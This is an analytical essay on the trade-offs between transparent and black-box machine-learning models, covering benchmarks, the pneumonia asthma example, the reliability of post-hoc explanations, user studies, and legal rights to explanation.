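The best-known case is the three-rule list for predicting arrests, which Rudin compared with the proprietary tool COMPAS. The two had similar rates of correct and false alarms on data from Broward County, Florida. But experts designed COMPAS from surveys. It isn't a machine learning model, and Rudin says it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that a secret tool had no clear advantage over a public one, but it is weaker evidence of how a rule list compares with a strong black box. Rudin cites other studies of reoffending in which standard machine learning methods and transparent models were about equally accurate.

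A short rule list also leaves less room for data-entry errors, an advantage that may not show up in a test on clean records. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error among the 130 or more facts that COMPAS needs (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3% for the three facts that the rule list uses. Not every error changes a prediction, but the longer questionnaire has more chances to lose accuracy in practice.

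In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict credit default and explain it afterwards. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the explained black boxes and the interpretable models. Her team submitted an additive model instead of following the instructions and won one of the prizes.

Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) reviewed studies that compared logistic regression with machine learning for clinical predictions. They found no average benefit from machine learning in comparisons with a low risk of bias, but it did look better in those with a high risk. This suggests that some of the reported trade-off came from how researchers tested the models.

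All this evidence predates the current methods for tabular data. A newer benchmark tests whether the conclusion still holds.

### The TabArena benchmark

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets with between 748 and 150,000 cases each. It tested most models with default settings and with 200 other randomly chosen configurations, then reported results for the default, the best configuration found by tuning, and a weighted combination of configurations.

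The models compared include the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which is the additive model described in the previous section, boosted trees, neural networks and tabular foundation models. A tabular foundation model is a network already trained on other tables. It can make predictions for a new table by taking that table's labelled cases as part of its input.

The benchmark ranks models by Elo rating, a system that comes from chess. A default random forest has a rating of 1000, and a lead of 400 points means that a model should win about ten comparisons for every one it loses. The benchmark also reports improvability,

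(model's error − best error) / model's error

averaged over the datasets. It measures how much lower the error of the best method on each dataset was.

| Model | Elo, default settings | Elo, tuned and combined | Improvability, tuned and combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1246 | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1206 | 1532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1432 | 1489 | 7.6% |
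| TabPFNv2 (foundation model) | 1317 | 1414 | 8.3% |
| EBM | 1202 | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest | 1000 | 1201 | 14.9% |
| Linear model | 856 | 919 | 30.6% |

With default settings, the EBM was level with LightGBM. After tuning and combining, it fell 240 points behind, so it should win only about one comparison in five. The linear model should win about one in 34 against LightGBM. Even RealMLP has an improvability of 6.4%, because no model was best on every dataset.

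TabPFNv2's rating understates its performance on small datasets. It handles at most 10,000 training cases, so Erickson and colleagues substituted the score of a default random forest on larger datasets. On the 33 datasets within its limits, TabPFNv2 beat the other models by a large margin.

The combined EBM's rating also doesn't reflect how hard the model is to read, because the leaderboard measures accuracy, not the number of curves and maps a person would have to inspect. Every EBM in the benchmark, including the default one, combines models trained on different parts of the data. Developers can average the curves of several additive models into one set, but the averaged model has to include every map that any of them used.

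### From ratings to mistakes

Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins, but not by how much. A model that loses narrowly on every dataset gets a very low rating, even though nobody would notice the difference in use. The scores on individual datasets are more informative.

For yes-or-no outcomes, TabArena uses the AUC, the share of pairs of cases that a model ranks correctly. An AUC of 0.799 for loan defaults means that out of 1,000 pairs of one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the model puts 201 in the wrong order. The table gives this number for tuned and combined models on seven datasets. The last column shows the best single model in any setting.

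| Prediction | Linear model | EBM | LightGBM | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default on home-equity credit | 214 | 201 | 201 | 199 |
| Default on a credit card | 255 | 216 | 215 | 212 |
| Return of diabetic patients to hospital | 352 | 335 | 328 | 328 |
| Onset of diabetes | 169 | 160 | 163 | 156 |
| Bankruptcy of Polish companies | 109 | 36 | 43 | 19 |
| Satisfaction of airline passengers | 35 | 14 | 5 | 5 |
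| Use of a coupon offered to a driver | 265 | 193 | 155 | 148 |

These are errors in ranking. The number of loans a bank would wrongly grant or refuse also depends on its approval threshold and its customers' default rate.

FICO used the home-equity data in its competition, so they show whether the 2018 result still holds. It does for the EBM, since newer models, including TabPFNv2, rank only about two more pairs per thousand correctly, which is less than the variation between test splits. The linear model ranks 13 more pairs per thousand incorrectly than the EBM, so fitting curves instead of straight lines seems to improve accuracy on these data.

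On at least 24 of the benchmark's 30 yes-or-no tasks, the EBM got at most about 10 more pairs per thousand wrong than LightGBM, and on several it did better. The clearest exception is the coupon data, where it got 38 more per thousand wrong, possibly because a driver's decision depends on several circumstances at once, which curves for single features and maps for pairs can't fully express.

Comparing transparent models only with boosted trees such as LightGBM can understate how much accuracy they give up. On the bankruptcy data, the EBM beat LightGBM, but TabPFNv2 made only about half as many ranking errors as the EBM.

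The gaps are larger in some tasks where the model predicts a number. These figures are again for tuned and combined models, and show typical error (root mean squared error) in each dataset's own units.

| Prediction | Linear model | EBM | LightGBM | TabPFNv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise made by an aerofoil | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| Strength of concrete | 8.15 | 4.37 | 4.21 | 4.12 |
| Property of a protein's structure | 5.14 | 4.23 | 3.38 | – |
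| House prices in Miami | 17,554 | 9,823 | 7,961 | 7,711 |
| Food delivery time | 8.27 | 7.41 | 7.37 | – |
| Healthcare insurance costs | 6,085 | 4,499 | 4,512 | 4,568 |

For the aerofoil, the EBM's error was a third larger than LightGBM's and 80% larger than TabPFNv2's. For insurance costs and delivery times, the EBM's error was about the same as LightGBM's.

These results fit the argument about noise in the data fairly well. An aerofoil's shape and the speed of the air largely determine how loud it is, so a flexible model has a precise pattern to learn. Insurance costs depend on accidents and illnesses that no feature predicts. But noise doesn't fully explain the results, since the EBM nearly matched the others on concrete and did much worse on house prices. The number of features that act together probably matters too, and the benchmark doesn't separate its effect from that of noise.

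### How tuning and data cleaning affect the comparison

LightGBM gained 326 Elo points from tuning and combining, and the EBM gained 90. Researchers who left every model at its default settings would conclude that the two were equally accurate. If they tuned and combined only LightGBM, they would find a gap of 330 points, compared with 240 when they did so for both. A paper that reports a trade-off, or the absence of one, needs to state how much effort went into each model.

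The same choice changes the ranking among the black boxes. The three highest-rated models would all have finished behind CatBoost if Erickson and colleagues had tuned them and done nothing else. Choosing configurations by testing on one held-out part of the training data, instead of rotating through eight parts, also made every model appear weaker than it was and gave an unfair advantage to models that already combine many components internally.

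The comparison seems to have been fair to the EBM. Its developers supplied the range of settings to search, and a few of its runs were allowed to exceed the one-hour limit, which slightly helped it. Some of the researchers who ran the benchmark had developed RealMLP, TabICL and TabPFNv2, but they published their code and results so that others can check them.

The choice of datasets can bias a comparison in either direction. Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks and kept only 51. The rejected datasets included at least 16 collections of handwritten digits or letters, on which nobody would use a rule list, and 118 datasets from physics equations. Equations have no noise and may combine many quantities, so including dozens of them could make transparent models appear to give up more accuracy than they do in lending or medicine. Earlier benchmarks also had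 many tiny datasets, which would tend to favour simple models.

Erickson and colleagues tested the models in TabArena on the existing columns without adding better features, and they acknowledge that adding them could change the ranking. TabArena therefore measures how much accuracy transparent models give up on a fixed table, which is the kind of comparison Rudin considers unrepresentative. She would have people refine the data after interpreting the results, and the benchmark doesn't test whether that narrows the gap.

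The benchmark also uses only random splits. Erickson and colleagues excluded 68 datasets that needed a different kind of split, such as one with training cases from earlier years than the test cases. The ratings therefore don't show whether a black box that wins on a random split would keep its lead when patients or borrowers change.

Because tasks differ, an average rating is a poor guide to a single application. *Position* (2026), a paper about the evidence behind claims of state-of-the-art performance, analyses TabArena's 30 yes-or-no tasks, 8 tasks with several classes and 13 numerical tasks separately instead of combining them. Even these groups are too broad for someone choosing a model, since the home-equity and coupon data fall in the same one. The benchmark is mainly useful for deciding which models to test. A bank can then train an EBM and a few strong black boxes on its own records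 and measure the gap directly.

### Images and text

Individual pixels mean little to people, so a transparent image model has to use features people can recognize. Rudin describes a network with a layer that, during training, selects typical parts of the training pictures for each class, such as the head of a blue jay. To classify a new picture, the network measures how closely the picture's parts resemble these prototypes and uses a weighted sum of the similarities to choose the class. Because the similarities are the calculation itself, they explain the result without a later approximation.

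Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from. But they are only partly transparent. Chattopadhyay and colleagues point out that the network learns its own prototypes, so they may not match the concepts a user has in mind, and a prediction may need a very large number of them. A person can see that the network classed two wings as similar without knowing which features the match was based on.

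Chattopadhyay and colleagues' own method starts from questions that people have written, such as whether a bird has a yellow belly. It chooses the question whose answer should reveal most about the class Y, given the answers so far:

next question = the q that maximises I(q(X); Y | earlier answers)

Here q(X) is the answer for the picture X, and I is the expected reduction in uncertainty, in bits. If eight species are equally likely, a question that splits them four and four has an I of 1 bit, while one that separates one species from the other seven has an I of about 0.54 bits. The method stops when the answers are enough to predict the class, and the list of questions and answers is the explanation.

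No other information about the picture affects the prediction, which is a stronger guarantee than a heatmap offers. A neural network still estimates the probabilities behind each choice, however, so people can read the evidence but can't check how the model weighs it. The explanations can also become long. The method needed about 199 questions on average to identify the topic of a news item from the HuffPost dataset, more than anyone could keep in mind.

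Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that their method's explanations were shorter and predicted the class better than those of two post-hoc methods, Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP. This result compares explanations, so it doesn't show that the method classifies pictures as accurately as an unrestricted network.

On text, the additive model Aug-GAM is 4 to 6 points less accurate than BERT, so it misclassifies 40 to 60 more texts per thousand. Most of the gaps between EBMs and boosted trees on yes-or-no tasks were much smaller, but those figures count ranking errors, so they measure lost accuracy less directly.

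### Language models with few connections

A classifier has one fixed task, whereas a language model has to write code, answer questions and continue any text it receives. Nobody has a short list of features that covers all these tasks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers at OpenAI tried to make the internal calculation itself easier to follow.

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network in which each unit usually connects to many others. The researchers trained small transformers while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. They then gave a model a narrow task, such as closing quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They removed everything the model didn't need for the task, which left a circuit made up of the units and connections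 that performed the task. Many units in these circuits corresponded to recognisable concepts, and the connections between them were simple.

For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser produced simpler circuits but worse predictions of text. Larger models predicted text better at the same level of simplicity. However, the researchers had difficulty keeping the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gemma-2-9B, the model in the sparse-autoencoder experiments described earlier, has about 9 billion weights.

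The models are also much less transparent than a rule list or an EBM. With a good deal of work, researchers can understand the circuit for one simple task, but not the whole model. A task such as summarising a legal document would involve far more of the model. So far, the loss in capability has let researchers explain only small pieces of behaviour.

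## When is a transparent model the better choice?

A transparent model is the better choice when it predicts about as well as the black box, or when reading it exposes enough harmful faults to make up for its lower accuracy. Researchers have found serious faults this way. But in experiments, ordinary users who could see how a model worked were sometimes worse at correcting its mistakes, so the benefit of transparency depends largely on who reads the model and what they are looking for.

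### Three rules and what they count as accurate enough

Murdoch and colleagues prefer a transparent model for any decision, as long as its accuracy and relevancy are reasonable. They set no threshold for "reasonable", but they say such models work best where the underlying relationship is simple or where accuracy isn't a concern. In practice, "reasonable" has to mean accurate enough for the purpose, so whoever defines the purpose has to judge whether a model qualifies.

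Rudin wants transparent models used for high-stakes decisions, such as bail, parole and medical treatment, unless nobody can build one that performs well enough. She suggests two possible laws. The first would forbid a black box for certain decisions if a transparent model with the same performance exists. The second, which is weaker, would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate transparent methods are on the same task.

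Under the proposed ban, a transparent model is accurate enough if it matches the black box. The ban would be hard to enforce, because failing to find such a model doesn't prove that none exists. Regulators would also have to decide how close counts as a match, since a small lead on a test set may be luck. The weaker law avoids both problems because it only requires the company to try transparent methods and publish the result.

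Some writers on medical ethics draw the opposite conclusion from high stakes, arguing that hospitals should use the more accurate model when errors can cause serious harm. A less sensitive test misses more patients, and those patients suffer whether or not their doctor understands the test. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends transparency against the charge that putting it first in medicine may be a "lethal prejudice". Those who make this charge consider a model's accuracy reasonable only if it is at least as high as that of the best available alternative.

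The choice between a black box with 86.0% accuracy and a transparent model with 85.2% accuracy depends on which rule is used.

| Rule | Accuracy the transparent model needs | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Murdoch and colleagues | Enough for the purpose | Transparent model, if 85.2% is enough |
| Rudin's proposed ban | The same as the black box | Transparent model, unless the gap is real; then either |
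| Accuracy first | The same as the best alternative | Black box, if the gap is real |

Rudin's ban and the accuracy-first rule both allow a black box if it really is more accurate than the transparent model. They differ over who has to prove that it is, and over which model to use when the two are equally good.

The deeper disagreement is about which errors to count. People who put accuracy first mostly count the errors that a test set reveals. Rudin also counts errors that the test set misses, either because its data share the faults of the training data or because the model is later used in conditions that neither covered. She gives the example of BreezoMeter's air-quality model, which Google used during the 2018 California wildfires. The model rated the air as good when other models rated it as dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. Outsiders couldn't find out why, because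 the model was proprietary.

Advocates of accuracy can answer that better testing is the remedy. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are effective. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* objects to this comparison, arguing that hospitals let only specialists operate radiography machines because they want operators who understand how the machines can fail. It concludes that whether to give up some performance for an explanation should depend on the case.

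A higher test score also doesn't guarantee better care. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of this debate, quotes the rebuttal that people don't respond to a model's output as they do to their own judgment or a colleague's advice. If doctors ignore a model's correct warnings, its extra accuracy doesn't help patients. This is a good reason to test doctor and model together, but it favours the transparent model only if doctors use that one better.

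The purpose of the decision matters too. According to *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, one study found that the public put accuracy first for medical decisions such as diagnosing a stroke, but valued explanations more in criminal justice. A patient mainly needs the right diagnosis, while a defendant also needs to be able to challenge the result. These preferences can help decide what a model is for, but they don't show which type of model makes fewer harmful mistakes.

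### The asthma rule

The best-known argument for transparency comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, and on another they led by about 0.02. The researchers still decided to use logistic regression on patients.

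They had also tried a method that learned readable rules, and one of them was the misleading pattern described earlier, that asthma lowers the risk of death. The neural networks had presumably learned the same pattern, since they were trained on the same patients.

The researchers knew several ways to repair the networks for asthma, such as retraining them without asthmatic patients. They rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else was wrong with them. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received more aggressive care, for instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. In the logistic regression, the researchers could see the weight on asthma and change it by hand.

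Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on the records of 9,847 of these patients and tested it on another 4,352. Of the 14,199 patients, 1,542 had died.

| Model | AUC on test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Additive model, curves only | 0.854 |
| Additive model with 10 maps for pairs of features | 0.858 |

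These differences are small, and some may be due to chance. But the transparent model was clearly no less accurate than the black boxes in the table. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, it was also as accurate as the best neural networks from the original project. Researchers in the 1990s had to choose between an accurate model and a readable one, but on these data a better transparent method made that choice unnecessary.

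The additive model had also learned the asthma pattern, and its curves showed other patterns that looked suspicious. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients sought or received care earlier. Caruana and colleagues would investigate before changing those terms. They could repair the asthma term by setting it to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk.

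A random test set could not have exposed this fault, because the asthmatics in it had received the same intensive care. The false rule improves predictions for those patients, so repairing it would probably lower the measured accuracy. The researchers also could not collect data free of the problem without withholding care from people who need it. When no ethical test can reveal a fault, reading the model may be one of the few ways to find it.

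The case is weaker evidence against post-hoc explanation, because nobody in the 1990s tried a modern explanation method on the neural networks. Anyone who suspected a problem with asthma could have compared a network's predictions for the same patients with and without the condition. The transparent model had the advantage that people could look through all its terms without having to suspect asthma first.

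Inspection also reveals only the errors that look wrong. In the additive model, cancer raises the risk of death, as a doctor would expect. But if intensive treatment saves many cancer patients too, the model still understates how dangerous it would be to send them home, and a doctor looking at the curve would have no reason to suspect it. Correcting the asthma term doesn't fix this problem for other patients, because the data show who died under the usual care, while a hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know who would die without it.

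### Can post-hoc explanations be trusted to show such faults?

Rudin and Murdoch et al. prefer transparent models partly because a post-hoc explanation may misdescribe the black box. Rudin argues that it must, because an explanation that matched everything the black box computes would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, so people can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

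This argument works against explanations that use a simpler model to stand in for the whole black box, but it is less convincing against narrower claims. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it would have approved her loan if she had owed $1,000 less. The bank can check this by changing the debt and running the model again, so the statement can be exactly true however complicated the network is. Rudin objects that such statements leave too much out, not that they are false.

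The 90% figure also doesn't measure whether a stand-in model and the black box agree for the same reason. This is a harder problem than disagreement, because developers can see when predictions differ and discard the explanation, but they can't tell from matching predictions whether the reasons match too. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated its scores with a linear model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in such data, so race can help predict a model's scores even if the model never uses it. The approximation could have been accurate without describing what COMPAS does.

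A heatmap can also be incomplete because it shows where the relevant pixels are but not how the network uses them. Rudin shows two heatmaps for one photograph, one explaining why a network might label it a Siberian husky and the other why it might label it a transverse flute, and they look essentially the same. Researchers who publish only the heatmap for the correct label hide this problem.

Many popular heatmap methods failed a sanity check in 2018 because they gave similar pictures for a trained network and for one with random parameters. Murdoch and colleagues note that the pictures looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines and involves no learning. Such a heatmap can look convincing because objects have outlines. Passing the check is only a minimum requirement, since a heatmap may change with the parameters and still misrepresent them.

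#### Why methods disagree

Two explanation methods can both be correct about a model and still rank its features differently. Suppose a lender's model adds 6 points of risk if an applicant has missed a card payment, a loan payment or both, and 2 points for a low income. An applicant who has missed both payments and has a low income scores 8. One method removes each feature alone and measures how far the score falls. The other uses the Shapley value, the rule behind SHAP.

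| Feature | Fall in score when removed alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Missed card payment | 0 | 3 |
| Missed loan payment | 0 | 3 |
| Low income | 2 | 2 |

Low income is the only factor that matters by the first method and the least important by the second. The arithmetic is correct in both, but the methods measure different things, and a user who sees only one column has no indication that the other exists.

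Even in a transparent model, which feature is most responsible for the output depends on the question being asked. But someone who can read the model's rule doesn't need to rank the features, because they can see, for example, that one missed payment counts as much as two.

#### Deliberate deception

A company can also build a model to mislead the explanation method. LIME alters a case at random and records how the prediction changes, and SHAP usually fills in hidden features with values from other cases. Many of the resulting cases could not occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. A lender that wanted to hide its use of race could train a second model to recognise these artificial cases. The system would then use race for real applicants and a harmless rule for artificial ones. Because LIME and SHAP test the system mostly on artificial cases, their explanations would show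 the harmless rule.

Researchers have built systems like this and fooled both methods. The trick requires a dishonest developer, so it gives little reason to doubt explanations that an honest team uses to debug its own model, but it matters when someone other than the developer audits the model. The auditor can still compare the system's decisions on real applicants, because the trick doesn't alter those decisions. If the company publishes a transparent model instead, the auditor only has to check that it is the model in use.

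Newer evidence hasn't removed these doubts. In the 2026 experiments described earlier, training seemed to improve some heatmaps more than the networks behind them, and measures of faithfulness often conflicted. Developers therefore can't assume that the explanation with the best faithfulness score is true.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* accepts that these explanations are approximations but argues that they can still be useful. A rough account may help doctors understand how a system behaves, make more accurate decisions with it, and justify those decisions. The claim about accuracy can be tested, as long as the test includes random explanations for comparison, as the one with hotel reviews did. The claim about justification is more worrying, because a doctor does not justify a decision by giving the patient a false reason for it.

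### A faithful account of an inaccurate model

A transparent model can describe itself perfectly and the world badly. Suppose a health score truly depends on two measurements as

y = 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ + noise

where both measurements have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. To keep the model short, a developer uses only x₂. With plenty of data, the fitted weight is

0.5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.1

Anyone can read this model, and it does add 2.1 points for each unit of x₂. But a doctor might conclude that raising x₂ by one unit, with x₁ unchanged, would raise the score by 2.1. That would be wrong by a factor of four, because the coefficient on x₂ partly reflects a measurement the model leaves out. High descriptive accuracy doesn't prevent this error, because it only means that the explanation describes the model correctly.

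Liu and Udell (2020), in *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, tested how explanations change as models become less accurate. They used 25 real datasets and eight pairings of a model with a feature-ranking method. They lowered accuracy by giving the models less training data, and they resampled the data 200 times. They measured how similar the rankings were across samples and how often the top three features matched the most common top three.

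On average, feature rankings became more consistent as accuracy rose, for both transparent models and black boxes. When accuracy was high, logistic regression weights gave the most consistent ranking for a model as a whole, but when it was low, boosted trees explained with SHAP did better. If a transparent model predicts poorly, people may therefore learn less about the data from its readable weights than from a post-hoc explanation.

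A method can give consistent explanations that are wrong. For example, one that always listed the features alphabetically would get a perfect score. The researchers lowered accuracy by removing data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a worse model from that of a smaller sample. Still, an explanation that changes whenever the sample changes can't be a reliable guide to the world, and this is as much a danger for transparent models as for others.

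Even a bad transparent model is informative to an auditor, because the model is what the auditor is studying. The same model would be a poor basis for medical advice. Murdoch and colleagues' two conditions, reasonable accuracy and relevancy, rule out the medical use but not necessarily the audit.

### Do readers of a transparent model catch its mistakes?

People who argue for transparency usually assume that anyone who can see how a model works will notice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, who estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear regression.

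Some people saw a model that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others saw one that used eight. Half of each group could see the model's weights, and the other half saw a black box. Another group had no model. The researchers chose the apartments so that all four versions of the model gave the same prediction in nearly every case, so any difference in behaviour among the people who saw a model could come only from how it was presented.

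In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. The last two were unusual one-bedroom apartments, one with two bathrooms and the other, which the researchers invented, with three. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its predictions for both were much too high.

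As the researchers had expected, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box. Following it more would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than they were.

On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the model's weights corrected it less than people who couldn't. On the two-bathroom apartment, the people who could see the weights also gave estimates further from the true price, and people without a model did better than people who had one. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave very similar results.

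The researchers suspected that the weights had distracted people from the odd layout. Two further experiments support this. In one, people estimated all the prices before they saw any model, and those who then saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than people had in the earlier experiments. In the other, some people saw a note that the apartment was unusual. The note helped them more than seeing the model's workings did, and it essentially eliminated the difference between clear models and black boxes.

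These findings bear on Rudin's argument about COMPAS, which doesn't take into account how serious the current crime is. She argues that with a transparent model, a judge could see the omission and allow for it. In the apartment experiments, one of the clear models visibly left out bedrooms, and the other gave them a weight that didn't depend on the number of bathrooms. Yet people who saw the clear models were less likely to correct the error. Judges have more training and more reason to pay attention, but they too might fail to act on an omission they could see.

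The experiments are weaker evidence about developers who examine a model before anyone uses it. The participants were paid a flat fee to estimate prices, and nobody asked them to look for faults. A property expert who saw a weight of $350,000 per bathroom might well have asked what happens when there are more bathrooms than bedrooms. Caruana and colleagues similarly used medical knowledge to examine the pneumonia model term by term. The studies are compatible if transparency helps experts who audit a model and hinders users who have to process a lot of detail for each case. A hospital could then have specialists inspect the full model but give doctors at the bedside something simpler.

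The apartment experiments also didn't include post-hoc explanations, so they don't show that a black box with explanations would do better. The results of Adebayo and colleagues' user study weren't encouraging for such explanations either.

### How much better must inspection be?

Some invented figures show when the chance of finding a fault outweighs a loss of accuracy. Suppose the black box scores 86.0% on test data and the transparent model 85.2%. Each has a hidden fault that the test data don't reveal, and that will cost 3 points in use unless developers find and repair it. Inspection finds the fault 30% of the time in the black box and 70% of the time in the transparent model. The expected accuracies in use are

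black box: 86.0 − 0.70 × 3 = 83.9%

transparent model: 85.2 − 0.30 × 3 = 84.3%

The transparent model comes out ahead, although it had the lower test score. In general, if A is the test accuracy, d the chance of finding the fault and c its cost, the transparent model is better when

d(transparent) − d(black box) > [A(black box) − A(transparent)] / c

Here the right-hand side is 0.8 / 3, so the transparent model is the better choice only if inspection finds the fault at least about 27 percentage points more often in it than in the black box. If inspection finds the fault 50% of the time in the transparent model and 30% of the time in the black box, the black box is still the better choice.

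The example assumes that each model contains a fault. If each has an even chance of containing one, the expected loss halves and the break-even difference doubles to about 53 points. The black box then does better, at 84.95% against 84.75%. If the chance is below about 27%, the black box does better even if developers always find the fault in the transparent model and never find it in the black box.

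Testing in the place where people will use the model also changes the answer. Suppose such a test would reveal 80% of the faults in either type of model, and inspection gets a separate chance to find the rest. The expected accuracies become

black box: 86.0 − 0.20 × 0.70 × 3 = 85.6%

transparent model: 85.2 − 0.20 × 0.30 × 3 = 85.0%

This supports putting accuracy first, but only where a good test is possible. A company can test a model that sorts photographs on as many new photographs as it likes, but a hospital can't withhold care from asthmatics to test a pneumonia model.

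Measuring harm in accuracy points also counts all mistakes equally. If the mistakes caused by the fault do five times as much harm as ordinary ones, their harm is equivalent to 15 points, and a difference in detection of just over 5 points is enough to justify a transparent model. Sending an asthmatic home to die is worse than admitting someone who would have recovered anyway, so such a fault can justify a transparent model even when it affects few patients.

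No general figure exists for the chances of detecting a fault, and the apartment experiments suggest that some users could be less likely to detect one in a transparent model. A team can estimate the difference between the models by planting known faults in both and asking the people who will inspect them to find the faults. The estimate may also change over time. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* predicts that doctors and patients will need explanations most while a system is being developed and first introduced. This fits the calculation, since undiscovered faults should be most likely then.

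The measured gaps in accuracy on yes-or-no predictions from tables are often small, so a transparent model can be the better choice even if it makes faults only modestly easier to detect. Where the gap is several points, as with some physical measurements, a fault would have to be very harmful to justify the transparent model, even if inspection always caught it.

### Do the laws on explanation require a transparent model?

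Laws in Europe and the United States give people a right to reasons for certain automated decisions. None of the main provisions requires a transparent model, but some require more than a plausible explanation.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people access to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. A recital, an introductory passage without binding force, also mentions a right to an explanation, and lawyers long argued over whether that right existed. Rudin pointed out that the GDPR calls for an explanation, not an interpretable model. She also found it unclear whether the explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful.

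The EU's Court of Justice answered part of this question in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, but it could be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

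A lender can satisfy this ruling with a black box, because it can change an applicant's data, run the model again and report what happens. Explaining decisions with a stand-in model that reaches them in a different way is riskier, since it may not describe the principles actually applied. A transparent model makes a true explanation easier to produce but doesn't meet the duty by itself. For example, an additive model with 46 curves may be readable to its developers but far too complex for someone applying for a phone contract.

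Other European laws differ in how much explanation they require. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the role an AI system played in certain high-risk decisions, and of the main elements of the decision, but only where other EU law doesn't already give such a right. A 2016 French law goes further for decisions by public bodies, which must disclose on request the parameters of the calculation and, where appropriate, the weights they applied to the person's situation. A public body that uses a points system can readily disclose these weights, whereas a neural network has nothing that a citizen could use in the same way.

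In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give specific principal reasons when they refuse credit. They can't just say the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet internal standards. Lenders usually list no more than four reasons. The rule makes no exception for complicated models and doesn't prescribe a type of model.

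A lender that uses a black-box model therefore has to extract its reasons with an explanation method, and the choice of method can change the notice. The applicant with two missed payments and a low income could receive a letter that lists either her income or her missed payments first. If she responded by raising her income, her risk score would fall from 8 to 6, but making up one missed payment would not lower it at all.

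## When is it best to combine transparent models with post-hoc explanation?

A combination is worth its extra complexity when each part does something the other can't, and when no single readable model would do the whole job as well. Murdoch and colleagues remarked that a combination is sometimes ideal but didn't say when, so the conditions have to come from the designs researchers have proposed. Developers can use explanations of a black box to build a transparent model, let a transparent model decide some cases and a black box the rest, put a readable layer on features that a network has learned, or apply post-hoc tools to a transparent model that is too large to read. The first design has produced transparent models that predicted better than the black box they were built from, but usually when the black box was weak or the comparison favoured the transparent model.

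### Building a transparent model from a network's attributions

Ha, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive wavelet distillation from neural networks through interpretations*, used a neural network's attributions, instead of its predictions, to distil it into a simpler model. Their transparent model describes a signal with a wavelet, which is a short wave-shaped pattern. Software stretches the pattern to several widths, slides it along the signal and records a coefficient for how well it matches at each place. Scientists normally choose a standard wavelet. Adaptive wavelet distillation searches for a new shape that minimises

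reconstruction error + wavelet loss + γ · Σ |attribution of each coefficient|

The reconstruction error is small if the coefficients are enough to rebuild the signal. The wavelet loss keeps the pattern mathematically valid and most coefficients small. The last term measures how strongly the trained network's output responds to each coefficient, and γ sets its weight. This term is small if only a few coefficients matter to the network, so the search favours the pattern that describes the network's behaviour with the fewest coefficients. The network doesn't change during this training, so it can't learn to produce misleading explanations.

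Ha and colleagues developed the method with scientists and tested it on two of the scientists' problems. One was to tell whether a cell had taken in material from outside. The protein clathrin gathers at the spot beforehand, and another protein, auxilin, arrives only if the process succeeds. The models had to predict the auxilin signal from 40 measurements of clathrin's brightness. R² measures their accuracy as the share of the variation in the auxilin signal that a model explains.

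| Model | R² on 1,005 test events |
|---|---|
| Linear model on a standard wavelet | 0.197 |
| Linear model on a wavelet adapted without the network | 0.231 |
| Neural network | 0.237 |
| Linear model on a wavelet adapted with the network's attributions | about 0.26 |

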